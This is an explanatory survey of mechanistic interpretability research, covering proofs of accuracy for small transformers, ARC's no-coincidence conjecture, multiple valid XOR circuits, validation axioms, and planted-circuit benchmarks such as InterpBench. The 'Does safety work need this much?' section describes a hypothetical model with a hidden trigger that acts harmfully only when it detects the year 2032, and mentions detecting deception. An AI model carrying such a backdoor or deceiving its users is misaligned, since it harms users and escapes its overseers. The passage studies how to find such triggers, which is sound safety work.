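A proof of accuracy is stricter than an estimate because it guarantees that the network does at least as well as stated. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) constructed such proofs for 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random seed to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Later proofs about networks that combine rearrangements of five items use the same idea.

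The transformers have a single attention head and no other hidden neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number smaller by 1, and copies the numbers it attends to. Given 5, 12, 29 and 30, it puts about 77% of its attention on 30 and nearly all the rest on 29.

The longest proof runs the network on all 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Shorter ones use the mechanism to deal with many inputs at once. Because attention takes a weighted average, a transformer of this kind is right on 5, 7, 30, 12 if it is right on simpler sequences such as 5, 5, 30, 12 and 7, 7, 30, 12. It is then enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs avoid going through every such triple, and assume the worst about whatever they do not calculate. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these:

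| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Avoid checking every triple | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| The same, but bound sums of terms less carefully | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The last column gives the number of unexplained dimensions, which is how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the structure assumed by the proof were correct. A proof with fewer unexplained dimensions relies on more understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. In the table, most of this pattern comes from the difference between the proof that runs every input and the other proofs. The others differ little in length or unexplained dimensions,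 but greatly in how much accuracy they guarantee.

A better explanation also gives a tighter guarantee for the same length of proof. Several proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. The more closely a network matched this assumption, the higher its guaranteed accuracy tended to be. For the group of proofs with the clearest trend, how closely the networks matched it accounted for 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy.

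The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. A hundred errors of 0.01 each can add up to 1, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several weight matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, concluded that explanations should give estimates based on the assumption that such errors mostly cancel, instead of guarantees. ARC attempts this for the same kind of transformer in a draft (2024).

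### Does every striking regularity have an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) assumes that the 432-parameter network has an explanation. Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that an apparently outrageous coincidence always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be threes, mathematicians would expect someone to be able to explain why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about Boolean circuits.

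The circuits are reversible, which means that every output comes from exactly one input. Each takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of them would have a 1 in 2^n chance of producing such an output, so the probability that none does is

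(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10, this is about 1 in 10^445, but some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, which plays the role of the explanation. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice does. The program's running time and the length of the advice must grow at most polynomially with the size of the circuit.

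ARC first tried ordinary circuits that always output 1. Many kinds of deep random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so this property would not be surprising, and a program could check it by trying a few inputs, without any explanation. With random reversible circuits, only about 1 in 2^n of the relevant inputs breaks the pattern, so sampling would almost never find an exception when n is large.

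If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every true statement of the form "no input does this" has a short proof. ARC does not believe that, so the conjecture allows the program to sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property, as long as it rejects nearly all random ones. *A computational no-coincidence principle* concedes that the advice might not describe any recognisable structure, in which case the conjecture could be true without supporting the idea behind it.

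The evidence so far is thin. According to Eric Neyman of ARC, small reversible circuits with the property had very obvious structure in ARC's experiments, but structure is easiest to see in small circuits. ARC researchers report that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. An old objection to Gowers's principle also applies here, which is that some facts may have no explanation shorter than checking them.

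In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks and take no position on whether it is true. They found that very wide random networks behave like random functions only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. An ordinary ReLU averages about 0.4, so it would have to be shifted down by that amount.

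A proof of the conjecture would show that short explanations exist for a certain kind of circuit, but not how to find them, so AlgZoo's problem would still be open. ARC writes that a disproof might lead it to change its research direction.

### Does safety work need this much?

Most safety questions are narrower than explaining why a network is right 95.3% of the time. A developer who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users could rely on a good deception detector without an explanation of the rest of the model. If only overall accuracy matters, sampling already measures it with little compute.

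ARC answers that sampling fails for rare events. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a test with 10,000 random inputs has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the probabilities of rare events in their random networks. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, their estimates had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. Sampling with the same compute would have about a 1% chance of seeing such an event once.

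The results are less favourable for trained networks. In Hilton's experiments on transformers with one to four layers, methods that examined the network's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than more sophisticated black-box methods, such as drawing more of the inputs likely to trigger the event.

The objection is therefore stronger against surprise accounting than against comparing estimates with sampling, and ARC now concentrates on that comparison. ARC also expects that partial success could be useful in practice. It does not require explanations that people can read, because people may not be able to understand the structures that matter for safety.

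An explanation that meets ARC's definition of full understanding could also miss behaviour that matters for safety. Suppose a model has a hidden trigger that makes it act harmfully only when the input indicates that the year is 2032. The trigger contributes nothing to the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so an explanation could account for all of that accuracy without mentioning it. To find the trigger, researchers would have to estimate the probability of the harmful behaviour on a distribution of inputs that includes the year 2032.

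## Can more than one explanation fit the same small network?

For some networks with fewer than 30 weights, thousands of explanations pass the usual tests, but ARC has not yet found one adequate explanation of its 432-weight network.

The standard example is XOR, the parity of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two different gate circuits compute it (NOR is 1 only when both of its inputs are 0):

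- NOT (x1 NOR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2)
- (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (x2 AND NOT x1)

A network with two ReLU neurons can compute XOR of two binary inputs in at least two ways. The first network has the neurons ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and its output is 1 minus their sum. The second has the neurons ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), and its output is their sum.

| x1 | x2 | NOR neuron | AND neuron | First output | "Only x1" neuron | "Only x2" neuron | Second output |
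|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same outputs on these four inputs. They differ on the input (0.5, 0.5), where the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. But the gate circuits are defined only for inputs of 0 and 1, so testing a trained network on (0.5, 0.5) can't show which circuit it follows.

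For these two networks, we can answer the question by looking at the neurons' values. The first network's neurons have the same values on (0, 1) as on (1, 0), so they cannot represent "x1 AND NOT x2".

### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether examining the internals of trained networks also narrows the possible explanations to one. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. Their first network learned XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Each of its 18 connections can be kept or removed, which gives at most 2^18 = 262,144 subnetworks, few enough for a computer to test them all.

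They tested two strategies. One looks for the place first and the algorithm second:

1. Run each subcircuit (a subset of the neurons and connections) alone, and keep those that still compute XOR perfectly.
2. Go through the neurons of each surviving subcircuit layer by layer. For each neuron, choose a cutoff that turns its activations into zeros and ones.
3. Accept the cutoff if the resulting bits are some gate of the bits already assigned to the neurons that feed into it.

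The other strategy starts with a gate circuit and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. Researchers test a match by copying values from one run into another. For example, the first hand-built network outputs 1 on the input (0, 1). If the AND neuron's value is replaced with its value on (1, 1), the output drops to 0, and the same replacement in the gate circuit also gives 0. The four inputs make 16 such pairs of runs, and in a perfect match the network and the circuit agree on all of them.

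Using the first strategy, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect subcircuits with an average of 535.8 gate readings each, or about 45,500 in all. For the second, they tried only two gate circuits, and both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. In another XOR network of the same size, they found 59 perfect subcircuits with 114,230 readings. Four of the 56 candidate formulas for XOR had a perfect match in that network.

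### What the large counts contain

One of those 59 subcircuits has two neurons in each hidden layer and 24 readings, which the paper lists in full. In half of the readings, the first neuron computes NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) and the second computes NOR. In the other half, the gates are swapped. Both assignments work because both neurons' activations fall as the number of ones in the input rises. For the first neuron, a cutoff of −0.003 separates (1, 1) from the other inputs, which gives NAND, while a cutoff of 0.321 separates (0, 0) from the others, which gives NOR. A reading needs one gate of each kind, because with two NANDs the later neurons could not distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1).

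Many of the other differences are less substantial. One reading describes a neuron in the next layer as the OR of the NAND and NOR neurons, and another as a copy of the NAND neuron. They differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input can produce. Merging all readings that give every neuron the same bit on all four inputs reduces the 24 readings to 6. The totals in the tens of thousands therefore probably overstate how much the explanations disagree.

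Six explanations still fit the network, and the choice between NAND and NOR remains. But some of this ambiguity comes from requiring every neuron to be a gate. We can describe the first neuron well without choosing between the two, by saying that its activation falls as the number of ones rises.

### More neurons and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer, each trained on a single gate. From the smallest networks to the largest, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches in the second strategy rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing, and the subcircuit search skipped any that kept more than 70% of the network. No network had exactly one gate reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match.

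When networks with three neurons per layer had to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. A network that computes only XOR has a lot of spare capacity, so it may have unusually many explanations. Networks with as little spare capacity as those used to study superposition might have fewer, but nobody could enumerate their explanations in the same way.

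To see whether the problem persists beyond toy data, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from handwritten ones. They searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 perfect subcircuits. The whole network must have at least as many, because each of these can be joined to the complete earlier layers to make a perfect subcircuit of the whole. However, the part they searched was as small as the XOR networks, so the result is better evidence about realistic inputs than about large networks.

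### Does it matter?

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to non-unique explanations, including that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique one. That works for prediction, but control can be harder because, if two perfect subcircuits share no hidden neurons, removing one may leave the other to produce the same behaviour.

Another response is to add criteria for choosing among explanations. Preferring the smallest subcircuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that a completely different explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron. They see more promise in a stricter version of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. This version would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever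 it leaves out. They also suggest combining several kinds of evidence, as neuroscientists do.

It may also be impossible to find a unique explanation. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions from different basic quantities.

### Trying to break the tie

*Which Circuit is it?*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, repeats the search on XOR and then looks for tests that distinguish the perfect subcircuits. The main network has two hidden layers of two neurons each, and its training inputs included random noise. Many of the perfect subcircuits were not contained in one another, so they were not just one subcircuit with spare connections added. The posts concentrate on two sets of neurons, numbered 34 and 44.

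| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Add noise to the inputs | No clear winner |
| Use inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) | No clear winner |
| Set neurons inside the subcircuit to normal values | 34 followed the full network slightly better |
| Set them to extreme values | Most subcircuits passed |
| Set neurons outside the subcircuit to normal values | Both passed |
| Set them to extreme values | Every subcircuit failed |
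| Exchange whole subcircuits between runs on different inputs | 34 alone did best on two of four scores |

The extreme values inside the subcircuit were probably uninformative because the network's activation function, tanh, is almost flat for large inputs, so most subcircuits give nearly the same output there whatever their structure.

The last test gave the clearest result. The two scores that favoured 34 measure whether the rest of the network could restore the right answer without the subcircuit, or spoil it. The complete network would score perfectly on both, since nothing lies outside it, so a fair comparison must also consider the subcircuit's size. The test could not distinguish between several choices of connections among the neurons of 34, which all compute XOR perfectly and had the same scores.

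The rankings also depended on how the network was trained. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, one subcircuit performed better on noisy inputs and another performed better on inputs far outside the training range. The four rows of the XOR table provide no reason to prefer either test.

### Four axioms and a 2-SAT solver

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter criteria and tries them on a harder Boolean task, 2-SAT. The input is a formula made of ORs of two literals (variables or their negations), joined by AND, and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. The formula (x0 OR x1) AND (x1 OR NOT x2) is satisfiable, for example when x0 is true and the other two are false. A formula that contains (x0 OR x1), (x0 OR NOT x1), (NOT x0 OR x1) and (NOT x0 OR NOT x1)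 is unsatisfiable, because every assignment makes one of them false.

They trained a small transformer on 1.2 million random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable. It was right on 99.76% of new formulas. According to their analysis, it works in three steps:

1. The first block (attention followed by a layer of neurons) parses the formula. At the second literal of each clause, attention goes mainly to that literal and the one before it, so this position comes to represent the whole clause.
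2. The second block tries out assignments. Five variables have 32 possible assignments. Only 34 of the block's 512 neurons matter for the answer, and each of them responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy.
3. The output layer computes something close to an OR. All 34 neurons push the answer towards "satisfiable", and one strongly active neuron is enough.

This is a brute-force search. A standard faster method follows chains of implications between literals and gives the same answers, so the answers alone cannot show which method the transformer uses.

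Testing the axioms means comparing the explanation with the network at every step. This requires two translations, one from activations to the explanation's symbols (such as a list of clauses) and one from those symbols back to activations.

| Axiom | Requirement | What it adds to matching outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | Run the explanation from the start up to some step. Its state must match the network's. | Tests the intermediate results |
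| 2. Component equivalence | Start one step of the explanation from the network's own previous state. The result must match the network's next state. | Shows which step is wrong |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | Replace the network's computation up to some step with the explanation's. The final answer must stay the same. | Tests whether the rest of the network can use the explanation's state |
| 4. Component replaceability | Replace only one step. The final answer must stay the same. | Tests one step's effect on the answer |

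An explanation may fail on some inputs, and researchers report the failure rate for each axiom. Testing each step separately is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If an explanation has twenty steps and each is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on every input.

### Do the axioms pick one explanation?

Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent cases where a satisfying assignment makes a neuron less active. The table gives 95% confidence upper limits on the failure rates.

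| Axioms | Parsing step | Neurons as simple lists | Neurons as decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: the states match | 0.004% | 31% | 18% |
| 3 and 4: the answer stays the same | 4.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Neither description of the neurons is better on all four axioms. Decision trees are better at predicting which neurons are active, while simple lists are easier to read and preserve the network's answer more often. The axioms measure this trade-off but don't determine which description to prefer.

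The 0.3% is also weaker evidence than it looks. If someone shuffled the lists among the 34 neurons, almost every neuron's description would be wrong, but together the neurons would still cover the same assignments, and one active neuron would still be enough for the answer "satisfiable". The results for axioms 3 and 4 would hardly change, but those for axioms 1 and 2 would, which is a good reason to require all four. Palumbo and colleagues point out a similar weakness in tests that move values between runs, which compare final outputs and do not directly check the internal states.

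The results also depend on the translations. A neuron counts as active above 0.5, but the researchers had to use 2 when translating "active" back into a number. Without this boost, the failure rates rose from 0.3% and 1.3% to about 13% and 25%. The parsing step does well only if (x0 OR x1) and (x1 OR x0) count as the same clause. If the order had to match, it would fail on 85% of formulas.

If any translation is allowed, the axioms cannot distinguish between some explanations. Suppose a network stores 1/x for a positive number x, and a rival explanation is that it stores x. A translation that computes reciprocals would make the rival fit perfectly. Palumbo and colleagues show that allowing only linear translations rules out the rival, because a straight line meets the curve 1/x in at most two points.

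The researchers also applied the axioms to the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had trained on modular addition. The explanation of that network has continuous intermediate values, so the researchers had to decide when to count two values as equal. When they used the values' effect on the later steps as the test, the explanation passed with a failure rate of at most 0.03%. When they instead rounded the values at the angle-adding step to one decimal place, axioms 1 and 2 failed on every input. The same explanation of the same network can pass or fail depending on a choice that the axioms leave to the researcher.

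### Neurons that are not gates

The searches for XOR circuits assumed that each neuron could stand for a gate. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) tested how often neurons meet a strict version of this assumption. A neuron passes if it takes at most two values over all possible Boolean inputs, so that one value can stand for 0 and the other for 1.

A model built from logic gates passes the test by design. Each of its units takes two inputs and applies one of the 16 possible two-input gates, and training adjusts the probabilities of choosing each input and gate. On random Boolean formulas, ordinary ReLU networks got the complete truth table right for 98.7% to 99.9% of the formulas, depending on their size, and the gate model did so for 97.1%. But only about 11% of the ordinary networks' first-layer neurons passed the test, and about 20% of neurons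 on average across the hidden layers.

Li and colleagues say that this casts doubt on the reasoning abilities of ordinary networks, but the experiment gives little support for that conclusion. Both kinds of model trained on every row of the truth table, leaving no unseen rows to test whether either had learned a rule or memorised the answers.

A neuron can also fail the test and still be interpretable. Another way to compute XOR is ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The first neuron counts the ones in the input, so it takes the values 0, 1 and 2 and fails. In the four-neuron code for six clauses, every neuron fails because several clauses share it, but each neuron's role is still fully known. The neurons in modular addition follow sines and cosines, which also take many values.

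Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. A neuron that always outputs 0 passes, and so does one that computes a random function with no description shorter than its truth table.

The test is more useful for measuring ambiguity. If a neuron takes exactly two values, there is only one way to separate them with a cutoff, so it computes one Boolean function of the inputs (apart from swapping 0 and 1). If it takes three values, there are two possible cutoffs. The counting neuron, for example, is an OR with a cutoff of 0.5 and an AND with a cutoff of 1.5. Méloux and colleagues' NAND and NOR readings of a single neuron arise in the same way. Most neurons in ordinary networks allow several cutoffs, so a researcher who describes them as gates should expect several Boolean functions to fit the same neuron.

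### A known task with an unknown mechanism

The ground truth of a Boolean task specifies only the correct output for each input. The truth table of XOR does not specify whether a network should compute it from NOR and AND or from "only x1" and "only x2", and training does not record which pair the network uses. When 85 subcircuits compute XOR perfectly, there is therefore no ground truth for which one is correct.

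For 2-SAT, too, the researchers knew which formulas were satisfiable but had to discover the brute-force search by studying the network. Researchers studying the group tasks also knew the correct outputs but not the mechanism, and rival accounts of the same networks predicted the same scores. The mechanism is known in advance only if someone chooses it first and builds or trains a network to implement it. Even then, more than one description may fit. For example, someone could build the counting neuron as an OR, and a tool could label it an AND.

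## Can networks with a known circuit be used to grade interpretability tools?

Grading an interpretability tool requires a network whose mechanism is known. One option is a planted model, a network built or trained to implement a circuit chosen in advance. Researchers can plant a circuit in a transformer by calculating the weights from a program, or by training the network until its internal values behave as the program specifies.

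### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each input position separately, and Tracr turns these into layers of neurons. Others average values from selected positions, and Tracr turns these into attention heads.

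One example program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x:

1. At each position, set is_x to 1 if the letter is x and to 0 otherwise.
2. Select the current position and all earlier ones.
3. Average is_x over the selected positions.

For the input "x a c x", is_x is 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr represents the program as a graph and lists the values each variable can take. It builds each operation individually, using a library of hand-made parts, then arranges the parts in layers and writes out the weights. Each variable gets its own dimensions. The compiled example stores 14 numbers at each position: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for the answer.

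### Training a network to follow a program

Most weights in a compiled network are zero, so it looks very different from a trained one. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore used gradient descent to train 86 small transformers to implement known circuits. 85 of the transformers follow RASP programs, and one follows a simplified version of the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to choose between two names.

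Their method, strict interchange intervention training, assigns each step of the program to a part of the network and swaps activations between runs. Suppose the program is (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4). Part A of the network should compute x1 AND x2, part B should compute x3 AND x4, and part C should do nothing. One swap then works as follows:

1. Run the network on the input 0011 and record the activations of part A. In the program, x1 AND x2 is 0 on this input.
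2. Run the network on 1100, but replace the activations of part A with the recorded ones.
3. Make the same replacement in the program. Now x1 AND x2 is 0 instead of 1, and x3 AND x4 is 0 anyway, so the program outputs 0.
4. Compare the network's output with 0, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference.

Both inputs normally give 1, so training on the correct answers alone would never teach the network to output 0 here. To output 0, the network has to make its output depend on part A as the program specifies.

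An older version of the method stopped there, and the networks it produced often did some of their computation in parts like C. The strict version also swaps the activations of part C and penalises any change in the output. A third term in the loss trains the network to give correct answers when no activations are swapped.

Gupta and colleagues tested their 16 main networks by swapping parts of each one. In 11 of them, swapping any part of the planted circuit changed practically every output. Swapping a part outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs in any network, and usually none.

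The planted circuits looked less complete when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them. In one network, zeroing the median part outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. They note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, but also that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate. Training on swaps only requires the parts outside the circuit to contribute the same amount on every input, and this amount need not be zero. The planted circuit therefore explains how the output varies between inputs, but the network may still need a constant contribution from the parts outside it.

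### Scoring a tool against the planted circuit

Many circuit-finding tools score each connection and keep the connections that score above a cutoff. To avoid choosing a cutoff, researchers often measure the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the planted circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen connection outside it. This equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of true connections found against the share of false ones included. A perfect tool gets 1, and random scores get 0.5 on average.

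For example, suppose a tool gives the two planted connections scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three other connections scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each planted connection with each of the others gives six pairs. The planted connection scores higher in five of them, so the result is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods in this way. One of them, ACDC, works backwards from the network's output and removes each connection whose replacement barely changes that output. The next table compares the other four with ACDC. The third column gives the chance that ACDC's result on a random task is higher than the other method's, so 0.5 means no difference.

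| Method | How it chooses connections | Chance that ACDC does better | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Estimates every connection's effect at once from gradients | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing on parts | Learns which parts to keep | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections to keep | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | Averages gradients over several intermediate points | 0.56 | 0.10 |

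An earlier comparison, based mainly on circuits people had found by hand, showed no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. Tests on networks with known circuits did show a clear difference, at least for the version of subnetwork probing that selects whole parts.

The ranking may partly reflect how the circuits were planted. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap test. Small gradients would put EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage, since both rely on gradients, although EAP-IG did well.

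### Good circuits that are not the planted one

When there is no planted circuit to compare with, researchers often test a circuit by replacing the activations on all other connections with those from a different input, then counting how often the output matches the whole network's answer. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used this measure on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in ordinary pretrained language models. They made each tool return as many connections or attention heads as the reference circuit, which was the planted circuit for InterpBench and a published one for the language models. The table gives average percentages for the language-model tasks and the range of averages across the ten InterpBench networks. For the task of choosing a later year, the percentages measure correct completions rather than agreement with the whole network.

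| Task | Reference circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten planted networks | 97.3–100 | 25.8–99.7 | 99.7–100 | 96.6–99.4 |
| Choosing between two names | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 |
| Choosing a later year | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Completing Python documentation | 34.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 |
| Completing an acronym | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 |

On every planted network, EAP-IG's circuits did at least as well as the planted circuit. They could do better because the planted circuits included every outgoing connection of each part, even those that contribute little, while a tool can choose the same number of more useful connections. A circuit can therefore match the network's behaviour almost perfectly without being the planted one, as in the XOR networks.

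Planted models are also useful for testing the scores researchers use to choose between circuits. A common score measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the whole network's. Geng and colleagues took pairs of equally large circuits found by the same tool and counted how often this score was better for the circuit that matched the network's answers less often on new inputs. This happened in 8.7% of pairs from the planted networks and 18.0% of pairs from the language models. When they produced the circuits by randomly altering the reference circuits instead, the rates were about 3.1% and 5.7%. In both comparisons, the error rate was roughly twice as high for the language models, although the tasks also differed.

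The errors became much more common when the score was calculated by replacing activations with zeros instead of activations from other inputs. On one planted network, the worse circuit got the better score in 72% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one. In those cases, it matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the better circuit. But InterpBench networks are trained to work with swapped activations and not with zeros, so they may exaggerate the advantage of swapping.

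### Grading explanations as well as locations

A tool can find the right connections without explaining what they do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 InterpBench networks to test how well language-model agents could supply that explanation. They gave the agents the location of each circuit and a few example inputs and outputs, and let them run experiments on the network. The agents then had to explain the circuits' 163 parts.

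Each agent assigned every part to one of five roles, such as combining two values or moving a value between positions. Depending on the agent's language model, 67% to 79% of these answers were right. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. The agents also described each part in words, and two language models graded the descriptions against the program. These grades were lower, averaging from 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually proposed reasonable hypotheses but often failed to test them properly because their plans were incomplete or their code was faulty.

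An agent is less likely to have read the answer if the circuit is planted. Khan and colleagues left out the task of choosing between names because its circuit is well known. But the planted circuits have fewer than two parts on average, so an agent that guesses the task from the examples may be able to infer much of the explanation without examining the network.

### How planted networks differ from trained ones

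In a compiled network, every variable has its own dimensions and the parts outside the program do nothing. A normally trained network usually has polysemantic neurons, features that share dimensions, and small effects spread over many parts. Networks trained with swaps are in between.

Networks trained with swaps have weights that look realistic. For the task of counting x's, Gupta and colleagues measured the KL divergence (0 for identical distributions) between the weights of an ordinarily trained network and those of two networks with a known circuit. It was 0.16 for the network trained with swaps and 6.87 for the compiled one. They also removed the parts that ACDC rejected at various cutoffs and measured the accuracy of what remained. Across five tasks, the accuracies for ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for networks trained with swaps and 0.57 with those for compiled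 networks.

Neither measure shows that the networks are equally hard to analyse. Two networks can have the same distribution of weights but arranged very differently, and two accuracy curves can rise and fall together even if one network is easier to analyse throughout. ACDC usually recovered circuits at least as well from compiled networks as from those trained with swaps, so training made the test harder. There is no such comparison with ordinary networks, because their true circuits are unknown.

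Swapping activations indicates difficulty more directly. The table shows how often swapping one part changed the output when the task was to choose between two names.

| Network | Median part in the circuit | Median part outside it |
|---|---|---|
| InterpBench network | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1.4% | 0.8% |

In the InterpBench network, almost any tool that measures effects should be able to separate the parts inside the circuit from the parts outside it. In GPT-2 Small, some parts outside the published circuit have larger effects than some parts inside it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two networks, because the InterpBench network uses a whole layer for each step, while the published circuit consists of individual attention heads. The published circuit may also be incomplete.

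### The same tests on compiled and discovered circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied the same statistical tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Test | Requirement | Evidence against the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit does the task as well as the whole network | One of them scores higher clearly more often than the other |
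| Independence | Without the circuit, the network loses all information about the task | The scores of what remains still depend on the whole network's scores |
| Minimality | Every connection matters | Removing a connection has no more effect than removing one added at random |

The compiled circuits behaved as an ideal circuit should, but none of the discovered circuits fully did. The one for induction, in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text, passed two of the three tests. The circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. For two of the discovered circuits, removing 20% of the connections barely changed how well they approximated the network. They were still much better than random sets of connections.

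A pass in these tests means only that the data did not reveal a violation, so a test with few examples is easier to pass. The results for the compiled circuits mainly show that the tests work when a network consists of a clean circuit and nothing else. The failures of the discovered circuits may mean that researchers identified the circuits imperfectly, or that the trained networks do not contain circuits so cleanly separated from everything else. The tests by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues cannot show which explanation is right, and a tool that assumes clean separation would do well on compiled networks in either case.

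### Making planted networks less tidy

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing their variables into fewer dimensions. They left the compiled weights fixed and trained only the mapping to the smaller space. The network that counts x's needed 6 dimensions instead of 14 to perform almost as well as before. It dropped letters irrelevant to the task and stored some of the other variables in overlapping directions.

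Compressing a compiled network can change its mechanism. A compressed network for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. The program used to compile the original therefore no longer described the network exactly, so researchers could not mark a tool wrong for disagreeing with the program.

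Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, planted several circuits in one network, all sharing the same layer of neurons. They hoped that training would produce polysemantic neurons, but did not have time to check. They also worried that parts outside the circuits could act as backups for one another, because the original training method swapped only one of them at a time. Their version swaps a random subset at once, half of them on average. Gupta and colleagues later used a similar method for 69 more networks.

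Networks with shared neurons would be especially useful for testing sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate overlapping features in a network's activations. Gupta and colleagues did not test any autoencoders on InterpBench, because each network performs only one task and has too few features for the results to mean much.

### Narrow finetuning leaves traces

Researchers also plant properties in full-sized language models. They take a pretrained model, train it further on a narrow set of texts (finetuning), then check whether a tool can reveal what they taught it. Here they know the training objective but not the circuit. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that narrow finetuning can make the test too easy, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

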